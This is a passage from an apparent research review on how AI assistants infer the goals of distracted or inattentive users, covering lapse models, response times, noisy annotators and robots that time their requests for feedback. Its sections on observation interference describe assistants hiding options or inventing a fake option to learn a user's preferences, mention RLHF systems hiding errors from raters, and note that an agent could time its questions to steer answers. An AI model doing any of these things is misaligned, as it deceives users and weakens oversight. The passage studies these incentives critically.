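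If the designer knows about this habit and λ is 0.1, tapping the first ticket in reply to an easy question changes the odds by a factor of only about 10, because distraction could explain it. Tapping the second still changes them by a factor of 2,981, because she never taps it when distracted. If the designer doesn't know about the habit, the assistant can list the tickets in random order. Her careless taps are then equally likely to land on either ticket, as the lapse model assumes.

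Shuffling the tickets does nothing about a distraction that lasts for several questions, as the call might. An assistant that treats lapses as independent then counts each careless tap as new evidence. Suppose the woman happens to tap the cheap ticket each time. The last column of the next table is for an assistant that expects her to be distracted 10 per cent of the time overall and, once distracted, to have a 90 per cent chance of still being distracted at the next question.

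| "Cheap" answers to easy questions during the call | Plain Boltzmann | Independent lapses | Lapses in stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 2 | below 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 3 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The assistant that expects distraction to come in stretches loses confidence sooner, because it also considers that she may have been distracted from the start. But it never becomes sure of the wrong goal. If she answers "fast" to one more easy question after the call, its probability that her goal is speed returns to 0.72, while the probability for the assistant that expects independent lapses recovers only to 0.30.

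*Dynamic noise estimation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two assumptions on data from decision-making experiments. One version of the model assumes a constant probability of random choice, and the other lets the subject switch between an engaged state and a random one. In simulations with long lapses, the random stretches raised the constant version's noise estimate for every trial, so it underestimated how well the subject did when engaged. The gain from the switching version was smaller on four real datasets. It fitted significantly better at the group level on two of them, and the median improvement in fit was between 0.16 and 1.21 per cent. The improvement was much larger for some individuals, and those are the people an assistant is most likely to misread.

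An assistant could also try to infer both the person's goal and how attentive she is. Contradictory answers to easy questions suggest that λ is high, but they could equally mean that she has no preference between the tickets. Lerner (2024) proposed letting β vary with the situation and learning it from several people who share a goal, in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. This would suit a person who finds certain situations difficult, but Lerner acknowledges that other cases call for a model of attention that changes over time. Lerner did not run the main experiments.

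Some researchers dispute that lapses are unrelated to preference. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* proposes that they are a way of trying out uncertain actions. In its experiments, changing the reward for one action changed only the lapses associated with that action. A model that treats every lapse as a blind guess would discard this information. The finding may not apply to a traveller on the phone, who is not exploring anything.

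### What economists infer from inattentive choices

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. If a person picks x when y is available, economists conclude that she prefers x to y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this assumes she noticed y. Someone who reads only the first page of search results may never see the item she would like best. They add that without any assumption about attention, her choices are compatible with every preference, because she might have overlooked everything except the item she picked. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about unknown biases has the same form.

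Masatlioglu and colleagues make progress with one modest assumption. Let S be the set of available options and Γ(S) the options the person notices. They call Γ an attention filter if

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Removing an option that a person had not noticed doesn't change what she notices. This holds whether she reads only the first page of results, is unaware that she has missed anything, or sensibly decides in advance which options are worth examining.

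Suppose the assistant offers a train, a coach and a flight, and the woman picks the train. It then withdraws the coach, and she picks the flight. If she had not noticed the coach, removing it would have left her attention, and therefore her choice, unchanged. So she noticed the coach and still picked the train, which means she prefers the train to the coach. Her choices do not show whether she prefers the train to the flight, because she may have overlooked the flight the first time or the train the second time. An agent that assumed she noticed every option would find only a contradiction, since she picked the train over the flight and then the flight over the train.

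An assistant that controls the list of options could run this test deliberately, but it would need at least three options. With only two, removing the one she did not choose leaves her nothing to switch to. The test also assumes that she would respond the same way if she saw the same list again, which is more likely if she habitually ignores the bottom of the screen than if a phone call distracted her. A shorter list may also lead her to notice options she had missed on a crowded one, which would break the rule for an attention filter.

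Other economists treat inattention as a choice. In theories of rational inattention, a person knows what she values but must spend effort to find out which option provides it, and she stops when more effort is not worth the improvement. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that if the cost of attention is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, she chooses option i with probability

P(i) = P₀(i) × exp(vᵢ / κ) / Σⱼ P₀(j) × exp(vⱼ / κ)

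where vᵢ is the value of option i, κ is the cost of attention, and P₀(i) is how likely she was to choose option i before she looked at this particular question. If P₀ is the same for every option, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/κ. Otherwise, her choices depend on what she expected as well as on what she prefers.

Suppose the assistant usually lists the better ticket first, so that P₀ is 0.8 for the first ticket and 0.2 for the second, and suppose the gap in value divided by κ is 2. If the first ticket suits her better, she picks it with probability 0.97. If the second suits her better, she picks it with probability 0.65, instead of the 0.88 that the Boltzmann model predicts. Her choosing the first ticket is therefore evidence of only 2.8 to 1 that it suits her better, while her choosing the second is evidence of nearly 20 to 1 that the second does. So the more she has come to rely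 on the assistant's suggestions, the less it can learn from her agreement.

Rational inattention also predicts that people lapse less when more depends on the answer. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives this result for choices between two options, where higher incentives reduce the lapse rate and make the person more sensitive to the difference between the options. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, by Caplin and Dean, reports experiments in which people doing simple tasks adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory predicts. An agent that assumes a fixed λ would discount such people's answers to important questions too heavily. But the woman can only pay more attention to an important question if she knows that it is important. If the call starts before she has read the question, her chance of a lapse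 does not depend on what the question is about.

### Quick answers and silence

The time a person takes to answer could give the agent information that her choice does not. The usual account is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The evidence builds up faster when the gap in value between the options is larger, so strong preferences produce quick answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that if the agent ignores the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options.

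Response times matter most when a person's choices are so consistent that they reveal little about how strongly she prefers one option. In the drift-diffusion model, if one option counts as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the gap in value between them. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses both choices and times to estimate preferences, and gives guarantees on how quickly the estimates improve with more data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system given only a few examples of each new person's choices cannot adapt to every possible person. Adding response times removes this obstacle under the drift-diffusion model.

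Distraction undermines this use of time. With the numbers from the travel example, the drift-diffusion model predicts that a hard question takes about three times as long to decide as the easy one. If the woman taps a ticket at once to clear the screen, the assistant would infer a strong preference from her speed and give the lapse more weight than if it had ignored response times. If the call delays a careful answer, the assistant would infer that her preference is weak. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) offers one solution, which is to model choices and response times jointly, with hidden engaged and lapsed states that tend to persist. In the lapsed state, no evidence builds up for either option, so the person picks each with probability 0.5.

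Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant writes, "I'll book the fast trip unless you object." If the woman wants the fast trip, she has no reason to reply. If she wants the cheap one, she stays silent only if she misses the message. If the assistant assumes that she reads everything, it will treat her silence as proof that she wants the fast trip. But if she misses half her messages, silence favours the fast trip by only 2 to 1, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.67. Three unanswered messages raise it to 0.89 if she misses each one independently. If all three arrived during the same call, they provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.67.

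A person may also read a question and run out of time. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) studied how people read colour-coded graphics with and without a second task. In its model, a missed response is a trial in which the evidence for neither answer reached its threshold before the deadline. On this account, silence can suggest that the question was difficult or that the person was busy, but it doesn't show that they chose the default option.

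### Tests with faulty teachers

Machine learning researchers have mostly studied unreliable answers by simulating them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which a program plays a human teacher. The learner controls a simulated robot that has to walk, press a button or sweep an object into place. It shows the teacher two clips of its behaviour, asks which is better, and learns a reward function from the replies. The ideal teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The faulty ones each depart from this in one way:

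- choosing by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1
- giving the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time
- giving more weight to the end of a clip
- calling two similar clips equal
- skipping the question when both clips are poor

Both learning methods tested worked well with teachers who skipped questions or called clips equal. On one walking task, a four-legged robot learned more from these teachers than from the ideal one. But the learners often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers, and label smoothing, a standard technique that stops a model from fitting its training answers too confidently, did not help. So in these tests a missing answer did less damage than a wrong one. But the learner discarded the skipped questions. An assistant that takes silence as consent turns some of them into wrong answers.

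On a question with two options, a teacher who is wrong 10 per cent of the time behaves like one who guesses 20 per cent of the time (λ = 0.2), since half of all guesses are right by luck. But the benchmark draws each mistake independently and favours neither clip. It therefore leaves out long stretches of distraction and bias towards one option, which make distraction hard to correct, so success on it is weak evidence that an agent can handle a distracted person. The same limitation applies to *RIME* (2024), a later method designed to withstand noisy preferences, which also used these simulated teachers.

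Studies of real annotators suggest that unreliable answers do not simply cancel out. Companies train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's responses and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at how the same people rated similar material in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and found that about 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions.

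In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the less consistent half also gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Guessing could still account for part of the difference. Blind guesses on a 100-point scale average about 50, so if attentive people rate most of the prompts above 50, people who guess will appear more permissive.

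Ghafouri and colleagues think inattention is not the main cause of these inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. In 44 cases where someone had rated identical material differently, they attributed only four to errors such as careless reading, 25 to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. But they based these judgements partly on the content of the material, and a person who gives a greeting 10 points and later 100 might also have been distracted.

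Organisations that collect such data usually try to find and remove careless people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 9.4 per cent of the training-phase tasks for the Community Alignment dataset were attention tests, and that the organisers removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that the remaining answers are difficult to check because preferences have no correct answer to compare them with. Removing people does little about temporary distraction. A traveller who answers carefully for ten minutes and then takes a call would probably pass the tests at the start, and her later, careless answers would go into the data.

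## When attention is scarce, should the agent wait, interrupt or simplify?

An agent that suspects a person is distracted can discount her answers, but it can also change when or how it asks. While the woman planning her journey is on the phone, the travel assistant could wait and do only what she has already approved, interrupt the call, or shorten its question to something she can take in at a glance. Researchers have tested waiting and interrupting on robots that learn from a human teacher, but most of what they know about simplifying comes from theory.

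### Waiting until somebody is watching

Several of the robot studies build on Policy Shaping, a method for learning from a person who watches a robot and presses "good" or "bad" after its actions. The robot also has a reward function from its designers, so it is not a goal-inference agent in the full sense, but it too has to decide how far to trust what the person tells it. Earlier methods converted each press into reward points. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), instead treat it as evidence about whether the action was right. Judging by the presses alone, the probability that an action is good is

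C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ is the number of "good" presses minus the number of "bad" presses the action has received in a given situation, and C is the probability that any one press is correct. The formula is Bayes' rule starting from even odds. Each "good" press multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), and each "bad" press divides them by the same amount. If C is 0.9, one "good" press gives a probability of 0.9, two give 0.988, and one press of each kind leaves it at 0.5. If C is 0.5, the presses carry no information.

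The robot then multiplies this probability by the one it has learned for the action from its own experience, and rescales the results so that they add to 1. An action that nobody has commented on counts as 0.5. In the version used in later robot studies, approval can therefore at most double an action's weight relative to an action without comments, while repeated disapproval can reduce it almost to zero.

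Griffith and colleagues also tested the effect of setting C wrongly. Their learner played small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher who commented on half its actions and was right 80 per cent of the time. When the learner assumed that C was 0.55, it learned barely faster than without a teacher. When it assumed that the teacher was always right, it learned faster than with the true value of 0.8. They warn that too much trust can still lead to a poor policy, especially if comments are rare, and recommend overestimating C slightly.

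The formula does not account for attention. An action without comments stays at 0.5 whether the teacher watched in silence or had left the room, and a press made during a phone call counts as much as any other. The robot also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is there, which can be dangerous because a learning robot has to try things out. A robot that already puts cups away reasonably well might break a lot of glass looking for a better method while nobody is there to stop it.

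In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (2018), Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz proposed Attention-Modified Policy Shaping (AMPS), in which a robot saves its exploration for when a person is watching. During that time, it chooses with equal probability between an action the person has not yet seen and one the person has approved. When nobody is watching, it repeats approved actions. If it finds no suitable action, it falls back on ordinary Policy Shaping.

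In simulation, AMPS helped most when the teacher's attention was scarce. The robot had to push a cup to a spot on the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the simulated teacher watched only two sessions of ten attempts each, AMPS earned 44 per cent more total reward over 100 attempts than ordinary Policy Shaping. The advantage fell to 26 per cent when the teacher watched half the time, and to 6 per cent when the teacher watched throughout.

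The evidence from real people is weaker. Fourteen people took part in a study with a physical robot, and the researchers used data from ten of them. AMPS scored slightly higher during the session, and higher again when the learning continued in simulation afterwards, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also told the robot when it had the person's attention. A household robot would have to work that out, and if it mistook someone looking past it for someone supervising it, it would start experimenting at the wrong time.

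### What an interruption costs

Waiting works if the decision can be put off and the agent has something safe to do in the meantime. The travel assistant may have nothing safe to do, and fares can rise during a long call, so it may have to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. *Value of Information* (2026) has the agent ask only if it expects the answer to improve the outcome by more than a fixed penalty per question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a similar rule in REVOIR.

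Distraction makes a question less useful and the interruption more disruptive. If there is a 50% chance that the woman will tap a ticket without reading it, the expected benefit of the assistant's first question falls from 0.38 to 0.19. An assistant that assumes careful answers and assigns every interruption the same penalty will therefore interrupt busy people too often.

The harm an interruption does also depends on its timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), which showed that people's results on a task depend on when they are interrupted, and work by Mark and colleagues (2008), which measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed interruption. It adds that recent frameworks for deciding when AI agents should ask all predict that timing matters, but do not measure how much.

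### A robot that calls its teacher

AMPS lets the person decide when to watch, so she may miss the moment when her feedback would be most useful. For example, she might watch a robot put away four cups, then be washing dishes when it picks up a plate for the first time. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the robot call for her attention.

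Active AMPS asks for attention only if two conditions hold:

- No action available in the current situation has received more "good" presses than "bad" ones.
- The robot has taken at least t actions since its last request.

The first condition means that the robot calls only when it knows of no action she would approve, and the second guarantees her a break. Once the robot has called, it behaves like AMPS under supervision, choosing evenly between new and approved actions. Between calls, it keeps to approved actions wherever it can.

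In the simulated task, a robot had to sort four cups of two colours into two boxes and then announce that it was finished. It lost 1 point for each action, earned 100 for a correct finish and lost 10 for a premature one, so a perfect attempt scored 96. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of 100 attempts each and compared Active AMPS with three alternatives, including AMPS Interval, which called the teacher at regular intervals. The area under the learning curve is roughly the total reward over the 100 attempts, and would be about 9,500 for a robot that was perfect from the start.

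| Method | Area under the learning curve | Actions that used the teacher's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Active AMPS | 8,880.6 | 18.7 |
| AMPS Interval | 7,999.7 | 184.7 |
| Policy Shaping | 6,987.1 | 203.1 |
| No teacher | 5,738.0 | 0 |

Active AMPS learned faster than regular asking with about a tenth of the attention. It needs so little because it stops asking about a situation after one approval. In one training run, the robot stopped asking altogether after 73 actions.

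But one approval is weak evidence if people press buttons carelessly. The robot used a C of 0.9, which assumes that one press in ten is wrong. Yet a single mistaken "good" ends its requests in that situation, and if it has no other approved action there, it will repeat the mistake whenever nobody is watching. The simulated teacher followed fixed rules and made no such mistakes, so the results do not show how often this would happen. The robot could instead wait until "good" presses outnumber "bad" ones by two, which would be safer but use more attention.

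The researchers also tested the method with twelve people, who had to copy lists of eight-letter words by hand at one table while teaching a robot at another. Each person completed three rounds of about fifteen minutes, one with each method, and the robot took twelve actions per round. The robot had some training beforehand so that Active AMPS would be at the stage where it starts asking less often.

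| Method | Who decides when the person watches | Words copied | Actions that received feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPS | The person | 76.75 | 5.83 |
| AMPS Interval | The robot, at regular intervals | 120.17 | 4.0 |
| Active AMPS | The robot, when it knows of no approved action | 136.25 | 3.0 |

People copied 77.5 per cent more words with Active AMPS than with AMPS, and the robot received 48.5 per cent less feedback. When the robot simply called at regular intervals, people still copied about 43 of the 60 extra words, so most of the gain came from not having to decide when to watch. Active AMPS, which calls more selectively, produced 13.4 per cent more words than regular calls, with 25 per cent less feedback.

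The robots learned about equally well in all three rounds, which is not surprising after only twelve actions. Participants rated Active AMPS as slightly less annoying than the alternatives, but the difference was not significant.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues assume that a request always gets attention, and their study's set-up made this true. Participants had agreed to follow the robot's instructions and wore red jackets. After calling, the robot waited until a camera detected something red in front of its table. Somebody at home might not hear the call, or might decide to finish the washing-up first. If the robot carried on as though they had come, it would try out new actions with nobody watching, which AMPS was meant to prevent. If it waited, it could stand idle for a long time. Detecting a red jacket also doesn't prove that the person wearing it is looking at the robot.

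### Asking when uncertainty exceeds the cost

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that does infer goals. A robot helps a person cook without knowing which dish she wants. The method, Bidirectional Action-Language Inference (BALI), uses a language model to suggest dishes that fit what she has said and done, and to score how well each fits. If she asks for a quick Italian dinner and then boils water, pasta becomes more likely, but the robot may still need to ask whether she wants red or white sauce.

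BALI is meant to ask only when the information it expects to gain is worth more than the interruption. In practice it compares the cost with its total uncertainty about the goal:

Ask if H[goal] > interruption cost × log(number of plausible goals)

The right-hand logarithm is the largest possible value of the entropy H, so the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, exceeds the cost. The cost is highest just after a question and falls linearly to a minimum. Suppose the robot is considering four dishes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its uncertainty is 1.36 bits, or 68 per cent of the maximum. If the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over ten turns, the robot waits three turns after its last question and asks again on the fourth.

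BALI first decides whether to ask a question, and only then looks for the one with the highest expected information gain. It can therefore interrupt when it is very uncertain but has no useful question to ask. The rule also doesn't account for what the person is doing, so a question counts as equally disruptive whether she is waiting for the pan to heat up or draining boiling pasta.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in 967 simulated cooking sessions based on 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. Without questions, the robot caused an average of 4.90 unnecessary steps per meal. With about two questions per meal, this fell to 4.10 with a small language model and 3.12 with a larger one. The robot's best guess at the dish was right on 57.5 per cent of turns without questions, 75.2 per cent with the small model and 78.9 per cent with the larger one. GOOD, which infers goals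 from dialogue alone, caused 13.44 unnecessary steps.

Questions helped most when the robot knew least about what the person might want. When it knew the 30 recipes, questions helped less, reducing the unnecessary steps it caused from 1.92 to 1.64. When it also knew many ways of cooking each recipe, it caused only 0.12 unnecessary steps without questions and none with them.

The simulated cooks made no errors and never changed their goal, so we can learn little about distracted people from these results. Three trials with a physical robot and members of the research group showed the system works outside simulation, but were too few to measure the effect of its questions. The experiments counted the questions but did not measure how much they disturbed people, so they cannot show whether the formula's penalty for asking is realistic.

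An agent can sometimes keep working while the person it needs is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent with several separate tasks that all depend on the same person. The agent can look for missing information itself, which leaves the person free to help with the other tasks, although each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If it asks, it can work on something else until the answer arrives. The travel assistant could text its question to the woman and compare hotels during the call, and she could reply when she has time. However, an agent that can choose when to ask could also time its question to make a particular answer more likely.

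### Showing the person less

An assistant can also save a person's attention by giving her less information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when this serves her interests. It extends the assistance game so that the person and the agent each see only part of the world. An action counts as observation interference if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person strictly more information.

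Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant that shares a person's goals can still have three incentives to interfere with the information the person receives: to make up for the person's errors, to pass on what only the assistant knows, and to find out what the person wants. By a classic result in decision theory, more information cannot make the expected outcome worse for someone who decides alone and always chooses the best option.

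Human error creates the incentive in an example about a computer manual. A person must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0 to her, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so she expects that setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

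| What she reads | Values she compares | Chance of the right choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, large difference | 7 and 0 | 0.999 | 6.99 |
| Full page, small difference | 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| Full page, on average | | 0.865 | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 0.982 | 3.93 |

The full page does worse than the summary because a Boltzmann-rational person often chooses wrongly when she knows that little depends on the choice. The summary hides which cases are unimportant, so she is fairly careful in all of them. Its benefit is small, about 0.07, because most of the mistakes it prevents are minor.

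It might seem that a more error-prone reader would need the summary more. In the Boltzmann model the opposite is true.

| β | Expected value with the full page | Expected value with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.41 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

The full page is better when β is below about 0.77. A very unreliable person is likely to choose well only when the difference between the options is large, so it helps her to know when the difference is large. Emmons and colleagues call this counterintuitive and prove that extra information never hurts when β is small enough. They also prove that it hurts when β is large enough, if it changes only how much better the best option is and not which option is best.

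They explain the example partly by saying that the longer page is easier to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. In the lapse model, a person who ignores the screen picks a setting at random, which is worth 2 on average. If she did this equally often with both texts, the summary's small advantage would shrink. If she instead ignored the full page 30 per cent of the time and the summary only 10 per cent, the full page would be worth 3.30 and the summary 3.74, a difference more than six times as large as in the original example. The case for simplifying therefore depends mainly on whether people pay more attention to short texts, and neither the example nor the proofs provide evidence about that.

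### Hiding and misstating options

A second incentive arises when the agent knows something that the person does not and cannot tell her directly. In one example, she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running calculations on graphics processors. The agent knows that only some of them will work with the rest of her software, so it removes the others from the list. Any version she then picks from the list will work.

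Removing an entry, taken on its own, leaves her with less information. But if she knows the agent removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy. They prove that every game of this kind has a best pair of policies in which the agent's policy does not interfere, even if some of its individual actions do.

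Sharing a person's goals can also make an agent more open. In another example, the agent installs software on a remote machine where error messages are switched off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment gives the person a payoff of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without error messages, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which gives her 0. With them, she runs it only when the installation has worked and gets 0.5 on average, so the agent switches the messages back on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI system can gain by hiding errors from the people who rate it.

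The third incentive, finding out what the person wants, can lead an agent to misstate her options. Suppose she has to choose one of two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, one made by AMD and the other by Intel, and she cares a little about the make. She cares much more about whether a computer specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones, but the agent doesn't know which type she prefers, and it will later have to choose between them for her. It can't learn this preference from her choice if it shows her the real options, so it makes one computer look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks.

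In the paper's example, her preferred make is worth 1 now and her preferred type is worth 10 later. Suppose the agent starts out considering each preference equally likely. If it shows the real options, she gets 1 now and an average of 5 later, or 6 in total. If it misstates them, she has only an even chance of getting the make she likes, but the agent then knows which type to choose, so she gets an average of 0.5 now and 10 later, or 10.5 in total.

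The agent could instead ask her. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agent and the person can exchange messages freely, there is always a best solution in which the agent does not interfere, and the person takes what she sees at face value and picks whatever is best for her at the time. The agent can tell her which versions of CUDA work, and she can tell it that she prefers graphics machines. But messages take time and effort, and either side may misunderstand them, so the agent could still have an incentive to interfere in practice. That incentive may be strongest with a distracted person, because the agent is trying to avoid asking her for anything. Messages also don't help the reader of the manual page, because neither side has private information to share in that example.

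Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception because the person can still have accurate beliefs. If she knows the agent's policy, or how likely each possible policy is, she can allow for the chance that a list is incomplete or an option is false. She will be less certain, but her probabilities will still match how often things turn out to be true.

This defence only works if she knows the policy. If she doesn't know that her assistant sometimes invents a graphics machine, she will believe that the machine exists, and most people would say that the assistant had deceived her. Giving her a summary is easier to defend, because the assistant can label it as a summary and link to the full page. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems in general could similarly disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

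### How much should the assistant hide?

An agent can convey what it knows by hiding options, but the person then can't use what she knows about those options. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated shopping game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first number for each product. The agent sees the second number for some of them, and can hide products from her before she chooses.

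When the second number was known for two products, the best strategy depended on how well she chose. When her choices were almost random (β = 0.01), the agent did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. As β increased, hiding many products did more harm. A separate test varied how much the agent knew. With no private information, it gained nothing by hiding products, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding them.

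The expected values are easy to calculate for the two extremes, a person who chooses at random and one who always picks the highest number she can see. The agent again knows the second number for two products and hides the products with the lowest expected second number.

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
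| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

An agent that helps a careful person should hide one product, and the gain is only 0.02. If it wrongly believes that she chooses at random, it hides four, and she gets 1.21 instead of the 1.33 she would have had without help. The opposite mistake is slightly worse. If the agent wrongly believes that a random chooser is careful, it hides one product instead of four, and she gets 1.05 instead of 1.21.

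The two mistakes differ in what the agent can learn afterwards. If it leaves four products on the screen and later finds out how satisfied she was, it can see over time that her choices are unrelated to what she likes. If it leaves only one, she has no choice to make, so nothing she does can show that the agent has underestimated her. The same applies to a travel assistant that sees the woman answer carelessly once, during a call, and from then on offers her only one ticket.

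## Can a question change the preference it asks about?

Asking a person a question can change what she later says and does. The effects are mostly small, and in many of the experiments that found them, people's preferences may not have changed. If the travel assistant asks the woman whether she cares more about time or money, and she starts choosing faster trips the following week, her preference may have changed, but so may other things. An agent built on CIRL treats θ as fixed, so it takes each new answer as further evidence about what she wanted from the start.

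### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the woman has usually chosen cheap trips but switches to fast ones after the assistant asks about her priorities. Her choices alone are consistent with four explanations.

| What changed | Example | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Her report | She still wants to save money, but says "fast" because her manager can read the conversation | In private, with her own money at stake, she goes back to the cheap trip |
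| Her belief about the facts | The question mentions that the cheap coach arrives at 3 a.m., which she did not know | People who learn about the arrival time without answering any question switch too |
| Nothing she already had: she formed a preference when asked | She took the cheap trip by default and had never weighed an hour against £20 | If the assistant varies the wording at random, first answers follow the wording and later answers follow the first |
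| Her preference | She had compared the options for years, knew the timetable, and preferred to save | The new choices last, in private and with the same facts, and similar people whom nobody questioned do not switch |

People already alter their reported preferences in the data used to train AI systems. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people adjusted their answers because they believed the answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they thought it should have.

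A changed preference is the hardest of these to establish because it requires a reliable record of what the user wanted before, and asking her for that record might itself change what she wants. Researchers get around this by questioning one randomly chosen group and not another. Comparing the groups shows the average effect of asking, but not which people's preferences changed. An assistant with a single user has no second group to compare. Persuasion makes the problem even harder because an argument can change beliefs and preferences together.

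### Asking people what they intend to do

Morwitz and colleagues (1993) reported in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* that asking people once whether they planned to buy a product made them more likely to buy it. Among people who had little intention of buying, repeated asking made a purchase less likely with each round. Both effects were weaker among people who had used the product before.

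Levav and Fitzsimons (2006) report in *When Questions Change Behavior* that, in a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 people, the question raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35 per cent. Few people buy a car in any six months, so this relative increase is small in absolute terms. They also describe a later study in which car owners who answered the question became more likely to buy the brand they already drove. This suggests that the question reminded people of an existing preference rather than giving them a new one.

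In one of Levav and Fitzsimons's own experiments, 99 students filled in a survey about what they ate and drank, spent an hour on unrelated tasks, and then chose between chocolate-chip cookies and rice cakes in what they thought was a taste test. The survey's last question differed between groups.

| How likely are you, in the coming week, to ... | Chose the cookies |
|---|---|
| consume orange drinks (comparison group) | 92% |
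| consume fatty foods | 65% |
| not consume fatty foods | 68% |
| avoid fatty foods | 38% |

The researchers recorded the choices without the students' knowledge, so these are differences in actual behavior. The wording mattered a great deal, although the last three questions ask for nearly the same information. But each group had only about 25 students, and someone who already thought she should eat less fat may just have remembered this when choosing. In another experiment, 145 business students reported flossing 6.25 times in two weeks if asked about their own plans to floss, and 4.11 times if asked about reading. These figures were self-reported, and a student who had predicted that she would floss may have wanted to look consistent.

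Larger collections of studies have found smaller effects. The averages below are in standard deviations.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests of questions about intentions or predictions | 0.24 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 96 studies of health behaviour | 0.14 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised trials on health behaviour | 0.06 |
| The same review | the 37 trials without a preregistered plan | 0.09 |
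| The same review | the 6 trials with a preregistered plan | −0.02 |

If half of a group would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises that share to about 60 per cent, and an effect of 0.06 raises it to 52 or 53 per cent. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) also found little support for four of the usual explanations, including the idea that questions bring existing attitudes to mind. *Can answering questions change health behaviours* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) counted questions about past behaviour as well as about what people think and intend.

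The most cautious estimate comes from Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*. They found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. The six preregistered trials, which include more than half of all the participants, had an average effect indistinguishable from zero. In one of them, researchers sent questionnaires about bowel cancer screening to nearly 20,000 people. But Miles and colleagues still found a small effect, 0.07, when they kept only the trials with a low risk of bias. The largest effect for any one behaviour was 0.50, for flossing, based on two trials with a total of 157 people.

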